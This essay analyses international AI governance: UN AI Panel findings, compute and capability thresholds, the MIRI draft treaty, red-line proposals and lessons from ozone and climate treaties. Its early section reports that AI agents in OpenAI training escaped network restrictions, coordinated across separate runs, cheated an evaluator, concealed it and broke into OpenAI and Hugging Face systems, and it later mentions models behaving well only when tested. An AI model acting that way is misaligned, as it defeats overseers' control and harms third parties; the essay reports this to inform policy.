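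Other findings show that AI development is concentrated in a few countries and companies. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15% and the rest of the world has 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and those elsewhere 13. Private companies made 91% of these models. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the staff to assess a frontier model themselves.

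The panel says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but acknowledges that scientists poorly understand how large this risk is and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from codes of ethics to legislation, and found little evidence that they work. This makes it hard for treaty drafters to know which national rules are worth copying.

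Some of its evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. It says that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, who can speak only for Google.

The panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed on 21 September. It deals with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

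According to the brief, loss of control requires an AI system to have a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that lets it do so. The panel thinks all three were present. One mundane lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better network security would help with the first problem but might not stop more capable agents that understood the safeguards and planned around them.

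The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It also made no recommendations, but it described practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. Its best argument for international work is that no company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. A full report is due in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York that May, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

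### The International AI Safety Report

On 1 July the panel called its preliminary report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. That slightly overstates its novelty, because the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023, had already appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, and about 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated the advisers who commented on drafts. The UN AI Panel can fairly claim a broader mandate, because the whole General Assembly created it, and a wider scope that includes education, jobs and languages as well as safety.

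| | IPCC | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists, from nominations by governments and observers | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | More than 100 experts under one chair |
| Speed | Six to eight years per cycle | Three months for the first report, about ten weeks for the first brief | About a year per edition, with shorter updates between |
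| Role of governments | Approve the outline, and the summary line by line | Appoint the members but do not approve the text | Nominate advisers, who comment but do not approve |
| Unpublished company information | No right of access | No right of access | No right of access, though companies comment on drafts |

The two AI reports agree on a good deal, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because they are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel also cites the International AI Safety Report when it describes the evidence dilemma and developers' control over testing. The two share a political weakness as well. The United States backed the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report but not the 2026 edition.

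### Where AI differs from the climate

Policymakers can rely on a climate report for many years without going far wrong. In 1990 the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. It gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021.

AI findings go out of date much faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every T months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

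2^(t/T)

The IPCC took 47 months to get from an approved outline to its 2021 report. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, the range given by the AI panel, it would grow about 100 to 3,400 times over 47 months, and roughly three to eight times over a year. The trend covers only certain software tasks and may not last, but even a much slower one would make the IPCC's timetable too slow for AI.

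The preliminary report was out of date almost at once. It described agents breaking safety rules in laboratories, and less than two weeks later OpenAI's agents were attacking a real company. The obvious solution is to issue thematic briefs, which the resolution allows the panel to do whenever it sees a need. The September brief took about ten weeks. On the same assumptions, the length of task that AI agents can complete would have grown by between a quarter and a half in that time, an amount readers can allow for.

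Speed increases the risk of error, however. The panel published its brief as an advance unedited version, without anything like the IPCC's rounds of review. Even with those reviews, a 2007 IPCC report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The claim came from a source that had not been peer reviewed, and the IPCC withdrew it only in 2010, after critics had used it against the organization. The UN AI Panel relies heavily on preprints and company announcements, so it will probably make similar mistakes. It would be sensible to mark the briefs as provisional and give the yearly report a full outside review.

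A harder problem is that companies hold much of the evidence. Only a developer's staff and the people they let in can see how an unreleased model behaves, whereas scientists in any country can measure air temperature. Some of the misconduct in OpenAI's systems had already happened when the preliminary report came out, but the panel could not have known about it. For its September brief, the panel had to rely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed, on METR's investigation and on published research, and there might have been no brief if the companies had disclosed nothing.

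Governments could respond by giving the panel rights of access, such as by obliging developers to send it reports of serious incidents or having national testing bodies share their results with it. The panel notes that trusted evaluators would need deeper access than they have now to check closed models for some internal signs of dishonesty. But its members include citizens of the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to show all of them the details of its companies' best models. *Racing to the Precipice* also describes the danger that developers who learn how close their rivals are will cut more corners.

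A small group of vetted evaluators could review the confidential material and publish only their conclusions. Everyone else would have to trust those conclusions without seeing the evidence, whereas anyone who doubts the IPCC can look up its sources. Incident reports seem the best place to start, because they can describe how a safeguard failed without revealing much about the model's capabilities or training.

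Better evidence may still not settle the argument, because governments also disagree about interests. Kratsios argued against international rules by telling the Security Council that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said almost the same thing when he welcomed the preliminary report, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," but he meant it as a reason for governments to study the evidence and act together without delay. No finding about AI agents would by itself make the two men agree on whether the UN should have a say.

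The panel also has not provided a probability of disaster, the fact that would matter most in the two-state game. The IPCC uses a fixed scale, on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and the UN AI Panel could adopt something similar. But there are no recorded cases of a severe loss of control to count, so the figure would summarize expert opinion. It might still be useful if American and Chinese scientists arrived at it together. If both governments then accepted a probability of 30%, each would still race unless it thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that the other would hold back, and a scientific panel cannot provide that trust.

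Even a panel with good evidence needs a body that can act on its findings. The parties to the climate treaty asked the IPCC in 2015 for its report on 1.5°C of warming, and later put the report's figures into a decision. The ozone treaty's expert panels report to governments that meet every year and can tighten the treaty's limits. The UN AI Panel reports to a Global Dialogue that makes no binding rules, and governments don't have to say how they will respond to the findings.

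The panel also could not fill this gap by proposing a limit, even if its mandate allowed it to. Scientists can estimate how much a model would help someone trying to make a virus, but they have no special authority on how much risk is tolerable or which companies should bear the cost of reducing it. Governments, not the IPCC, chose the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement, then asked the IPCC what it would take to meet it. They have not yet chosen a comparable goal for AI.

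## What the rule would limit or require

Even if governments agreed on a goal for AI, they would have to turn it into duties that developers can carry out and outsiders can check. Most proposals contain one or more of five duties, ranging from accident reporting to a ban on superintelligence. Governments would impose all five on companies through national law.

| Duty | Who must act | What triggers it | What would show a breach |
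|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Developers, and governments that pass the reports on | An event, such as agents leaving their test environment | An incident that a victim, an employee or a foreign government reveals first |
| Test models and admit outside evaluators | Developers | A planned release, or a stage of training | A missing test report, or an evaluator whom the company turned away |
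| Respect red lines | Developers, users or governments, depending on the line | A forbidden use or ability | Proof of the use, or a test that reveals the ability |
| Obtain a licence | Developers, and perhaps data centre owners | A training run above a set amount of compute | A large run without a licence |
| Build no superintelligence | Every member state and everyone on its territory | Work towards such a system | Forbidden training or research |

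### From incident reports to a ban

A duty to report incidents is the easiest rule to accept because it restricts nothing. The EU and California already require such reports, so a treaty could begin by having governments share them. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm. If the duty covers only known incidents, a company has a reason not to look closely. The rule probably also needs to require companies to record what their agents do and review the records.

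The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), endorsed by a group of leaders, calls for mandatory tests before release. Such tests would come too late for dangers that arise during testing, as happened with OpenAI's agents. A regulator could instead require tests before a company uses a model internally, or each time a training run passes a fixed amount of compute.

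Someone must also decide which results are bad enough to stop a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would give that power to an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Auditors would examine the company's information security and management as well as the model, because a model that passes every test is still dangerous if someone can steal it.

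Under a licensing rule, a developer may not begin training until an authority agrees. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for oversight at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes the lowest figure, about a three-hundredth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Some proposals have several tiers. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory, and would forbid even that laboratory to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. The spread suggests that the thresholds reflect each drafter's caution more than any measurement of danger.

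Developers would recognise superintelligence only after building it, so a workable ban has to limit something that can be measured beforehand. Most drafters choose to limit compute.

### Compute thresholds

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, and outsiders can estimate the figure from the chips and electricity involved. By the rule of thumb C = 6ND, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes

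6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is well above the EU's line of 10²⁵. But researchers keep finding better data, model designs and training methods, so the same performance takes less compute each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C today will take

C / gᵗ

after t years. With g = 3, the example needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two. It drops below the EU's line after about 14 months, although it is as capable as before and, if it was dangerous, as dangerous.

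The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rely on it for the draft treaty they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. If the halving time were 14 months, the example would still need 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, just above the EU's threshold, but if it were five months, the example would need only 1.3 × 10²⁴. Their data also stopped in 2023, and Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the factor was by then about four a year.

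Progress can also come in jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute requirement about sevenfold. That was equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and a regulator would have had little warning.

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold regularly. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggest a review as often as every couple of months. But to keep covering the same capability at g = 3, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years and 1.2 × 10²³ after four, which is less than half the compute used to train GPT-3. Each cut would bring more universities and small companies under the rule and make it possible to break the rule with fewer chips.

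The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is a growing share of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts. Developers can do this to an existing model, including one that someone else trained, so a threshold that counts only the first training run misses it. Drafters could count reinforcement learning too, but they would have to decide whether to include failed attempts, practice problems written by a second model, and updates made over several years.

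Heavy computation at the time of use is even harder to account for in a rule based on training compute. A finished model needs about 2N operations to produce a token, or 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the model in the example. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers instead of 1,000, it uses roughly 100 times as much compute and may solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training total stays the same. The training run in the example takes as much compute as producing 45 trillion tokens, and a company with many customers could produce more than that.

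In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) used the size of the first training run as a proxy for danger because they thought AI safety was too poorly understood to support a better measure. They warned that agreements might later have to cover further training and use. AI development had already begun to shift in that direction, as OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, two months earlier.

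Compute thresholds are still an easy way to decide which developers deserve attention, which is why Heim and Koessler recommend them as an "initial filter", but they are a much worse way to judge which models are safe.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold would not erode as training requires less compute, because a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon would cross it however little compute was used. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they settled for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

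Test results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a biology exam is probably no help to a weapon maker, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because making a weapon also takes laboratory skill. He suggests starting with evidence that would persuade a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts do better with the model than without it, and working backwards to cheaper tests. This seems the right way to choose tests, but a full trial could take months, and the developer may have a stronger model by the time the results arrive.

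Tests can miss abilities that a model has. A small change in the wording of a question can alter the score a good deal, and users may later find methods that the testers did not try. Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Some of the uncertainty is simply statistical. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about

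3 / n

A model that completes a thousand trials without misbehaving could still have a misbehavior rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day could misbehave 3,000 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The UN AI Panel raised the risk that a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Such a model could pass any number of tests, so evaluators would need to look inside it or observe it in real work.

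Testing a finished model reveals dangerous abilities only after employees may have started using it and a thief could copy its parameters. Tests during training would catch some abilities sooner. But Scher and colleagues point out that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, a regime has to control the use of that model as well as future training.

Because tests are inconclusive, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes a meeting in Beijing where scientists including Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao called for limits on AI development. The meeting was part of the IDAIS series of dialogues, whose *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden on developers, who could use rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs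 to show that their systems will not cross the lines. Nobody can yet prove much about the behaviour of a frontier model, so a strict regulator could turn this requirement into a ban, while a lenient one could accept whatever tests the company had run.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI is an American research institute that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in November 2025, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using most existing AI.

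Article I forbids states from developing superintelligence or allowing anyone under their jurisdiction to do so. Article II defines it as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser has to prove only that the developer exceeded a limit. Developers can therefore know in advance where the line is, although Scher and colleagues admit that their numbers are guesses.

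The limits on training are in Article IV.

| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

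These caps are strict. Training Llama 3.1 took about 38 times the maximum computation allowed for a new model, and by mid-2025 somewhere between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit. The draft would not withdraw these models, since anyone can already download many of them. It would use a separate cap on further training to stop developers from improving them much.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of them, run efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore train a small model, but training a forbidden one would be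 impractically slow. The regime would also track new chips from the factory, and states would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was being used for, its owner would have to switch it off.

Articles VIII and IX restrict research because better algorithms would undermine the other restrictions. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. After three years it would be less than one chip, and inspectors would have to monitor personal computers. Scher and colleagues consider that unacceptable, and perhaps impossible, so they would stop the research instead.

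The restrictions would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread a training run over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research states must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned research. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal. To check compliance, inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research and track where they work. The team estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, a manageable number to track, but conferences in the field attract around 70,000 people.

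The revision procedure is meant to keep the treaty up to date with the technology. The technical body would test the models that the treaty permits to see whether the caps were still low enough. If delay would be dangerous, its director-general could change a cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. It could also amend the treaty by consensus. Other members could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years.

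Scher and colleagues think the vetoes will protect the caps from pressure to loosen them, but a veto can also prevent the caps from being tightened. If efficiency improved despite the research ban, an unchanged cap would allow more capable models each year, so the United States or China could weaken the treaty just by blocking a lower cap. Other states would also have reason to complain, because they would be accepting in advance whatever the two governments later agreed, and could escape only by leaving the treaty.

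The treaty would be difficult to leave. It would have no end date, and a state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes as perhaps the closest precedent, was much less demanding. It ran for 15 years, with an option to extend, and allowed withdrawal on six months' notice.

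The main criticism of the draft is that it asks governments to accept large and certain losses to avoid a danger that many of them doubt. Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They list the lost benefits of better AI, the loss of the American lead, possible leaks of secrets through inspection and harm to industry, and say the political will does not exist. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these losses. In the meantime, they suggest smaller steps, such as the United States and China notifying each other before the largest training runs. Governments that accept the 10% figure should find the argument hard to resist, but the draft gives others little reason to agree.

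The research ban is the part most likely to cause unintended harm. A method that makes a chatbot cheaper to train may do the same for a medical model, so officials would struggle to separate the two. The ban might also conflict with freedom of speech in the United States. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and in 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a rule is constitutional.

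Part of the draft may also be out of date. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that ordinary use of existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. A year later, the AI employees' letter warned of a rush to automate AI research. If existing models can now do a significant part of that research, a treaty would have to monitor what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

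### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks for much less. Its supporters include more than 300 prominent figures, among them 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but as of December governments had not done so.

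Some of the campaign's example red lines forbid uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, deceiving people into thinking that a chatbot is human, or scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Others forbid behaviours by AI systems, such as helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. A ban on a use needs no compute threshold, since a small model in charge of a missile is as unacceptable as a large one. But evidence of a breach may be hard to obtain if it is held inside a military command. A ban on a behaviour depends on the same imperfect tests as any capability threshold.

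This approach has an important political advantage over the MIRI draft because governments could adopt one line while still debating the next, and most developers could continue to train larger models. The campaign reports that six workshops in five countries independently produced the same list of concerns: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children.

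Agreement on a list of topics is a modest achievement, however. The main criticism of the call is that it endorses no specific red lines and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them in later talks, the step at which states are most likely to disagree. The unfinished talks on autonomous weapons show how long that step can take.

The campaign's examples show how much the wording matters. One would prohibit AI that can copy or significantly improve itself "without explicit human authorization". A company that authorised its agents to design their successor would not cross that line, though this is close to what the employees' letter warned about. Another would prohibit systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them. Read literally, it could outlaw every open-weight model, because a developer cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. A third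 concerns AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Whether a model crosses that line depends partly on how fast defenders work, which its developer does not control.

The campaign also says some red lines already exist, but several of its examples, such as UNESCO's recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, are not legally binding.

### A treaty that waits for a trigger

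States could also agree now on restrictions that apply only once AI reaches an agreed level of danger. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues is partly conditional in this way. Audits would begin at once for models above a compute threshold, and only the order to pause would depend on what the auditors found. A fully conditional treaty would impose no requirements until AI reached the agreed level of danger.

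A conditional treaty suits governments that disagree about the risk. In the two-state game, a state that put the probability of disaster at 5% would race whatever its rival did, but it might still sign because it would expect the restrictions never to apply. A state that put the probability at 30% would sign because it expected them to apply.

The disagreement would return when someone had to declare that AI had reached the trigger. States could dispute test results, and the state whose company had built the model would have the strongest reason to do so, because it would lose the most from a pause. A compute threshold would be harder to dispute, but like any other compute threshold, it would become less useful over time.

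Waiting also uses up time that a regime would need to prepare. Scher and Thiergart found that most methods for checking compliance require years of research and development, so few would be ready if preparations for a treaty began only at the trigger. Scher and colleagues add that chips will have spread further by then, and governments may have built secret data centres. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, tells governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

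A sensible compromise would start the audits and chip registers immediately and postpone only the limits. But a government that doubts the danger would have to pay for inspections from the first day, so it would have less reason to sign. States could reduce later disputes by agreeing in advance on the test that would trigger the limits. For biological weapons, they could adopt a trial like Righetti's and decide how much a model would have to improve non-experts' performance to trigger the limits, before anyone knew whose model would do so. No comparable trial exists for loss of control, because nobody can safely stage one.

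## Getting states to join: what climate and ozone treaties show

A government that doubts the danger has little reason to sign an AI treaty, but even one that accepts the danger may stay out. If other states restrict their developers, it gets most of the extra safety without joining or restricting its own. Economists call this free-riding. The same problem arose with the ozone and climate treaties, and nearly four decades of results show which methods got states to join.

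### Why a treaty can stay small

Suppose that ten states can each restrain themselves at a cost of c = 3.5, and that each state's restraint is worth b = 1 to all ten, including itself. If only one state restrains itself, it loses 2.5. If all ten do, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. But when k states restrain themselves, each of them gets k − 3.5, while each of the others gets k.

The economist Scott Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that stable treaties on problems of this kind are often small. In this example the stable treaty has four members. Each gets 0.5, and none leaves because the other three would then lose money and give up. A fifth state would cut its own payoff from 4 to 1.5 by joining, so six states stay out and each gets 4, eight times what a member gets.

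Members can change this by reserving a benefit s for themselves, or by imposing a penalty of the same size on outsiders. A state then joins if

s > c − b

which here means more than 2.5. If the penalty is a refusal to trade, it grows with the membership. Say that each member's refusal costs an outsider 0.5. With four members the penalty is only 2 and nobody else joins, but with six it is 3 and everybody does. So the same rule can fail or succeed depending on how many states start it.

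### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to cut | Fixed schedule for every party, with more time for poorer ones | Fixed targets for industrialised states | Each party chooses its own pledge |
| Pressure on outsiders | Trade bans | None | None |
| Members | 197 states and the EU | 191 states and the EU; the United States never ratified | 193 states and the EU |
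| Withdrawals | None | Canada, 2012 | United States, 2020 and again in 2026 |
| Outcome | Use of the controlled ozone-depleting substances down about 99% | States with targets met them, but global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half from 1990 to 2012 | Emissions still higher in 2024 than in 2015, though forecasts of warming have fallen |

The Montreal Protocol controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The 1987 text required rich countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by the late 1990s. Expert panels then reported that this was too little and that industry could do more, and by 1992 the parties had agreed to phase them out completely by 1996.

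They could move this fast because the protocol lets them tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The change binds every party about six months later, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment that each state must ratify. An AI treaty would need a similar adjustment procedure to keep its compute threshold up to date.

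The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten more years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid their extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Rich countries had paid more than $4 billion into it by 2020. China and India had refused to join without such a fund; China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Parties stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later stopped selling CFCs to them and buying their refrigerators and other goods that contained the chemicals. South Korea, which exported such goods, joined in 1992.

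It is harder to say how much of the 99% is due to the treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, was already working on substitutes and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), argued that governments would have made most of the cuts of the late 1980s anyway. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two thirds of its ozone would be gone by 2065. Comparing the real world with that one overstates the treaty's effect, since some governments would surely have acted alone as the damage grew.

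The substitutes were partly a result of the protocol itself. Eugénie Dugoua found in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that research on them increased sharply after governments signed it. The treaty probably mattered less for the first cuts in rich countries than for the complete phase-out and the cuts in China and India, which had little reason to pay for cuts on their own. But universal membership did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities cracked down.

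The ozone problem was also unusually favourable for the United States, the country that mattered most. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates, which put the Montreal Protocol's cost to the United States at about $21 billion and its benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mainly from preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. In the terms of the ten-state example, the United States' b exceeded its c, so it had no incentive to free-ride. For Kyoto, the US figures were $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits.

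The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, in 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that exempted them, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Canada ratified but left in 2012, when it was far above its target.

All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it, according to a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen, although nine did so only by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. Much of the overall reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former communist countries, most of which happened before the protocol existed. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), by Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, estimates that the treaty itself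 reduced emissions within the committed countries by about 7% but did not reduce the emissions caused by their consumption, because they imported more from countries without targets. A partial AI treaty could have the same result if companies in member countries could not train certain models at home and bought them from unregulated developers abroad instead.

The Paris Agreement attracted broad membership by requiring less of its parties. Each party must submit a pledge every five years, but it decides what to pledge and has no legal duty to achieve it. Only about a dozen parties met the February 2025 deadline for the latest round of pledges. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and it faced no trade penalty for either exit.

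Even so, the Paris Agreement may have had some effect. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that warming would reach 2.3–2.5°C if governments carried out their pledges and 2.8°C under existing policies, compared with forecasts of 3–3.5°C at the time of the Paris conference. But the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese manufacturing that began before 2015, and nobody has convincingly separated the effect of cheaper panels from that of the pledges. The yearly negotiations remain difficult. CBC Barbados' *Guterres commends Barbados for punching above its weight globally* reports that the November 2026 climate conference, COP31, ended without agreement on an overarching outcome.

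### The climate club

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, argued that climate treaties fail because they carry no penalty. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, and taxing all imports does that better than taxing only steel or cement.

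He divided the world into 15 regions and simulated which of them would join. Without a tariff, no club survived. At carbon prices of $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of around 2% was enough to get every region to join. At $50 it took about 5% to get nearly full participation, and at $100 even a 10% tariff left much of the world outside. This follows from s > c − b, because a stricter rule raises c faster than it raises any one region's b.

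The simulation assumes that outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs of their own, and trade law would have to change to permit the penalty. No government has tested the full design. The G7 launched a "Climate Club" in 2022, but without the tariffs that led countries to join in the simulation. The EU has come closer. Since January 2026, its importers have owed a charge for the emissions from making steel, cement and a few other goods. Turkey passed a law for its own carbon market in 2025, partly in response to the planned charge.

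### Why AI is easier to start and harder to finish

An AI treaty could begin with very few members. The Montreal Protocol took effect only when states with two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, and drafters could write a similar condition in terms of compute. But the United States has 75% of the computing power that the UN AI Panel counted, so it could meet a two-thirds condition alone. The threshold would have to be above 85% to also require China, which has 15%. Neither country would then be bound while the other was free, the concern that kept the US Senate from accepting the Kyoto Protocol.

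The gain from staying out, however, is likely to be much larger than in the ozone case. An outsider would be free to build models that the members had given up, and the more effective the members' restraint, the further ahead it could get. Tariffs of the size Nordhaus studied look small next to that gain. China exported about $3.6 trillion of goods in 2024, so a 10% tariff in every foreign market would cost its exporters roughly $360 billion a year if they absorbed all of it. A government that expects advanced AI to determine which country leads the world might well accept that loss. The United States, with its large home market, could probably bear such a penalty even more easily.

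A single holdout also matters more for AI than for climate. Greenhouse gas cuts add up, so a treaty that covers 90% of emissions can achieve much of what a universal one would. If the danger from AI is one uncontrollable system, covering the same share of frontier developers may achieve very little, because the rest could still build it. For more ordinary harms, such as poorly contained agents that attack foreign networks, partial membership would help roughly in proportion to the share of developers covered.

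AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of the CFC substitutes. If developers could show that some kind of advanced AI was reliably controllable and about as useful as riskier systems, states would give up little by restricting those systems and would have little incentive to free-ride. Dugoua's finding gives some reason to hope that a treaty would encourage research into such AI, but chemists in 1987 had a much better idea of what they were looking for than AI researchers do now.

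States without frontier developers matter to this bargain because some supply essential parts of the chip industry, others could host data centres for a developer that wanted to avoid the rules, and together they are a large market. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that India, South Korea, Japan and the UK did not join the September call for control of frontier models when it was launched. India has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. A rule that limits new models but leaves existing ones with their owners would freeze that gap unless it also offered something to the countries without advanced AI.

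### What the rest of the world asks for

A November 2026 summit in Barbados produced the clearest list of demands so far. Its Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for AI, to give each country a basic level of computing power.

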